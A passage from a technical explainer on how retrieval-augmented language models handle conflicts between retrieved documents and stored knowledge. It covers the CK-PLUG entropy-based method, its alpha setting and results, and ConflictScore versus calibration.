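Since models are poor at reporting a conflict, a program could try to detect it from the output probabilities. *Parameters vs. Context* (2025) proposes a method of this kind, CK-PLUG, which works while the model is generating text and requires no training. *Parameters vs. Context* (2025) defines the Confidence Gain of each token as

CG = H(without the document) − H(with the document),

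where H is the entropy of the next-token distribution. A positive value means that the document made the model more certain of its next token. A negative value means that it made the model less certain, and CK-PLUG treats this as a sign of conflict.

On Natural Questions, supporting documents greatly reduced the entropy at the words that carry the answer, and contradicting documents increased it, though less clearly in two of the four models. By this measure, contradiction typically made the models less sure of the next word, but the change in entropy doesn't show which answer lost probability.

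In the football example, the Confidence Gain is 0.13 for text A, −0.26 for text B and 0.02 for text C, so CK-PLUG would flag only text B, which left Argentina and Spain almost equally likely. The test would therefore miss a conflict if a false document made the model fully confident in the document's answer, as text A did, and would treat that document as support.

For a flagged token, CK-PLUG gives each likely candidate x the score

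α · log p₀(x) + (1 − α) · log [p₁(x) / p₀(x)],

where p₀ and p₁ are the candidate's probabilities without and with the document. The first term favours the stored answer, and the second favours whatever the document made more likely. At α = 0.5, the terms in p₀ cancel and the ranking is the same as without CK-PLUG. At α = 1, only the stored distribution counts. At α = 0, the method becomes a form of contrastive decoding, like the remedy of Jin and colleagues, except that it acts only where it detects a conflict.

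The table shows the memorization ratio, which is higher when the model gives more answers from memory. All the documents were false versions of Natural Questions passages.

| Model | Ordinary | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50.2% | 12.3% | 41.4% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.5% | 9.9% | 42.1% | 71.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.9% | 17.2% | 55.9% | 72.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.3% | 9.0% | 27.1% | 63.2% |

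The α setting controls which source the models use. Changing only the flagged tokens also kept the text usable. With α = 0, Llama 3 gave one of the two candidate answers in 82.4% of its replies when CK-PLUG changed only flagged tokens, but in 53.8% when it changed every token.

Whether a given value of α helps depends on whether the text or the model's stored answer is right. With α = 0, text B makes the model switch from Argentina to Spain, as it did under Jin and colleagues' rule. This corrects the model if the text is right and the stored answer is out of date, but makes the model repeat the text's error if the text is false. In the test with false documents, setting α to 0 raised the share of Llama 3's replies that repeated the document's answer from 43.9% to 63.5%.

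CK-PLUG can also choose α automatically, as

α = H(with) / [H(without) + H(with)].

But the method acts only when the entropy is higher with the document, and α is then always above 0.5, so the automatic setting favours the stored answer every time it intervenes, whether that answer is right or wrong. For example, a correct text might give Spain a probability of 0.45 and Argentina 0.40, so that without the method the model would narrowly choose Spain, the right answer. The text raises the entropy from 0.75 to 1.01, which makes α about 0.58. Argentina then scores −0.44 and Spain −0.79, and the model returns to its outdated answer, Argentina.

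Despite this, the automatic setting did slightly better than ordinary retrieval in 20 of 24 combinations of model and task. On Natural Questions, the gains were 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points. The largest gain overall was 6.4 points, for Llama 2 on a fact-checking task where its stored knowledge was nearly as good as the search results. Two of the four losses came on T-REX, a fact-completion task where the models were far less accurate without retrieval. One would expect this pattern from a method that favours stored knowledge. The averages don't show how often the method replaced a correct answer from the context with a wrong one from memory.

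### Acknowledging that sources disagree

A system could also tell the user that its sources disagree. ConflictScore measures whether an answer does this. Calibration can't, because it compares confidence with accuracy, regardless of what the answer says about the evidence.

In a hypothetical test, two models each answer ten questions, with two conflicting sources per question, and each gets five right. The first model gives a single answer with 50% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its users never learn that the sources conflict or what the other answer is. The second model describes both sources and their disagreement every time, but it picks one with 95% confidence, so it is overconfident by 45 points. The untrained Llama's reply about Kang's home planet resembled the second model's answers because it noted the conflict and still stated 80% confidence.

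A test of calibration during conflicts needs to specify how it marks answers that report both sides, because the marking rule can change whether the model's confidence looks justified. Liu, Wang and colleagues count an answer as correct if it contains the true answer anywhere in its text. Under that rule, "Rigel VII or Blargon-7" would count as correct and high confidence in it would look justified, although the user still wouldn't know which planet was right. A stricter rule that accepts only a single answer would count the same reply as wrong.
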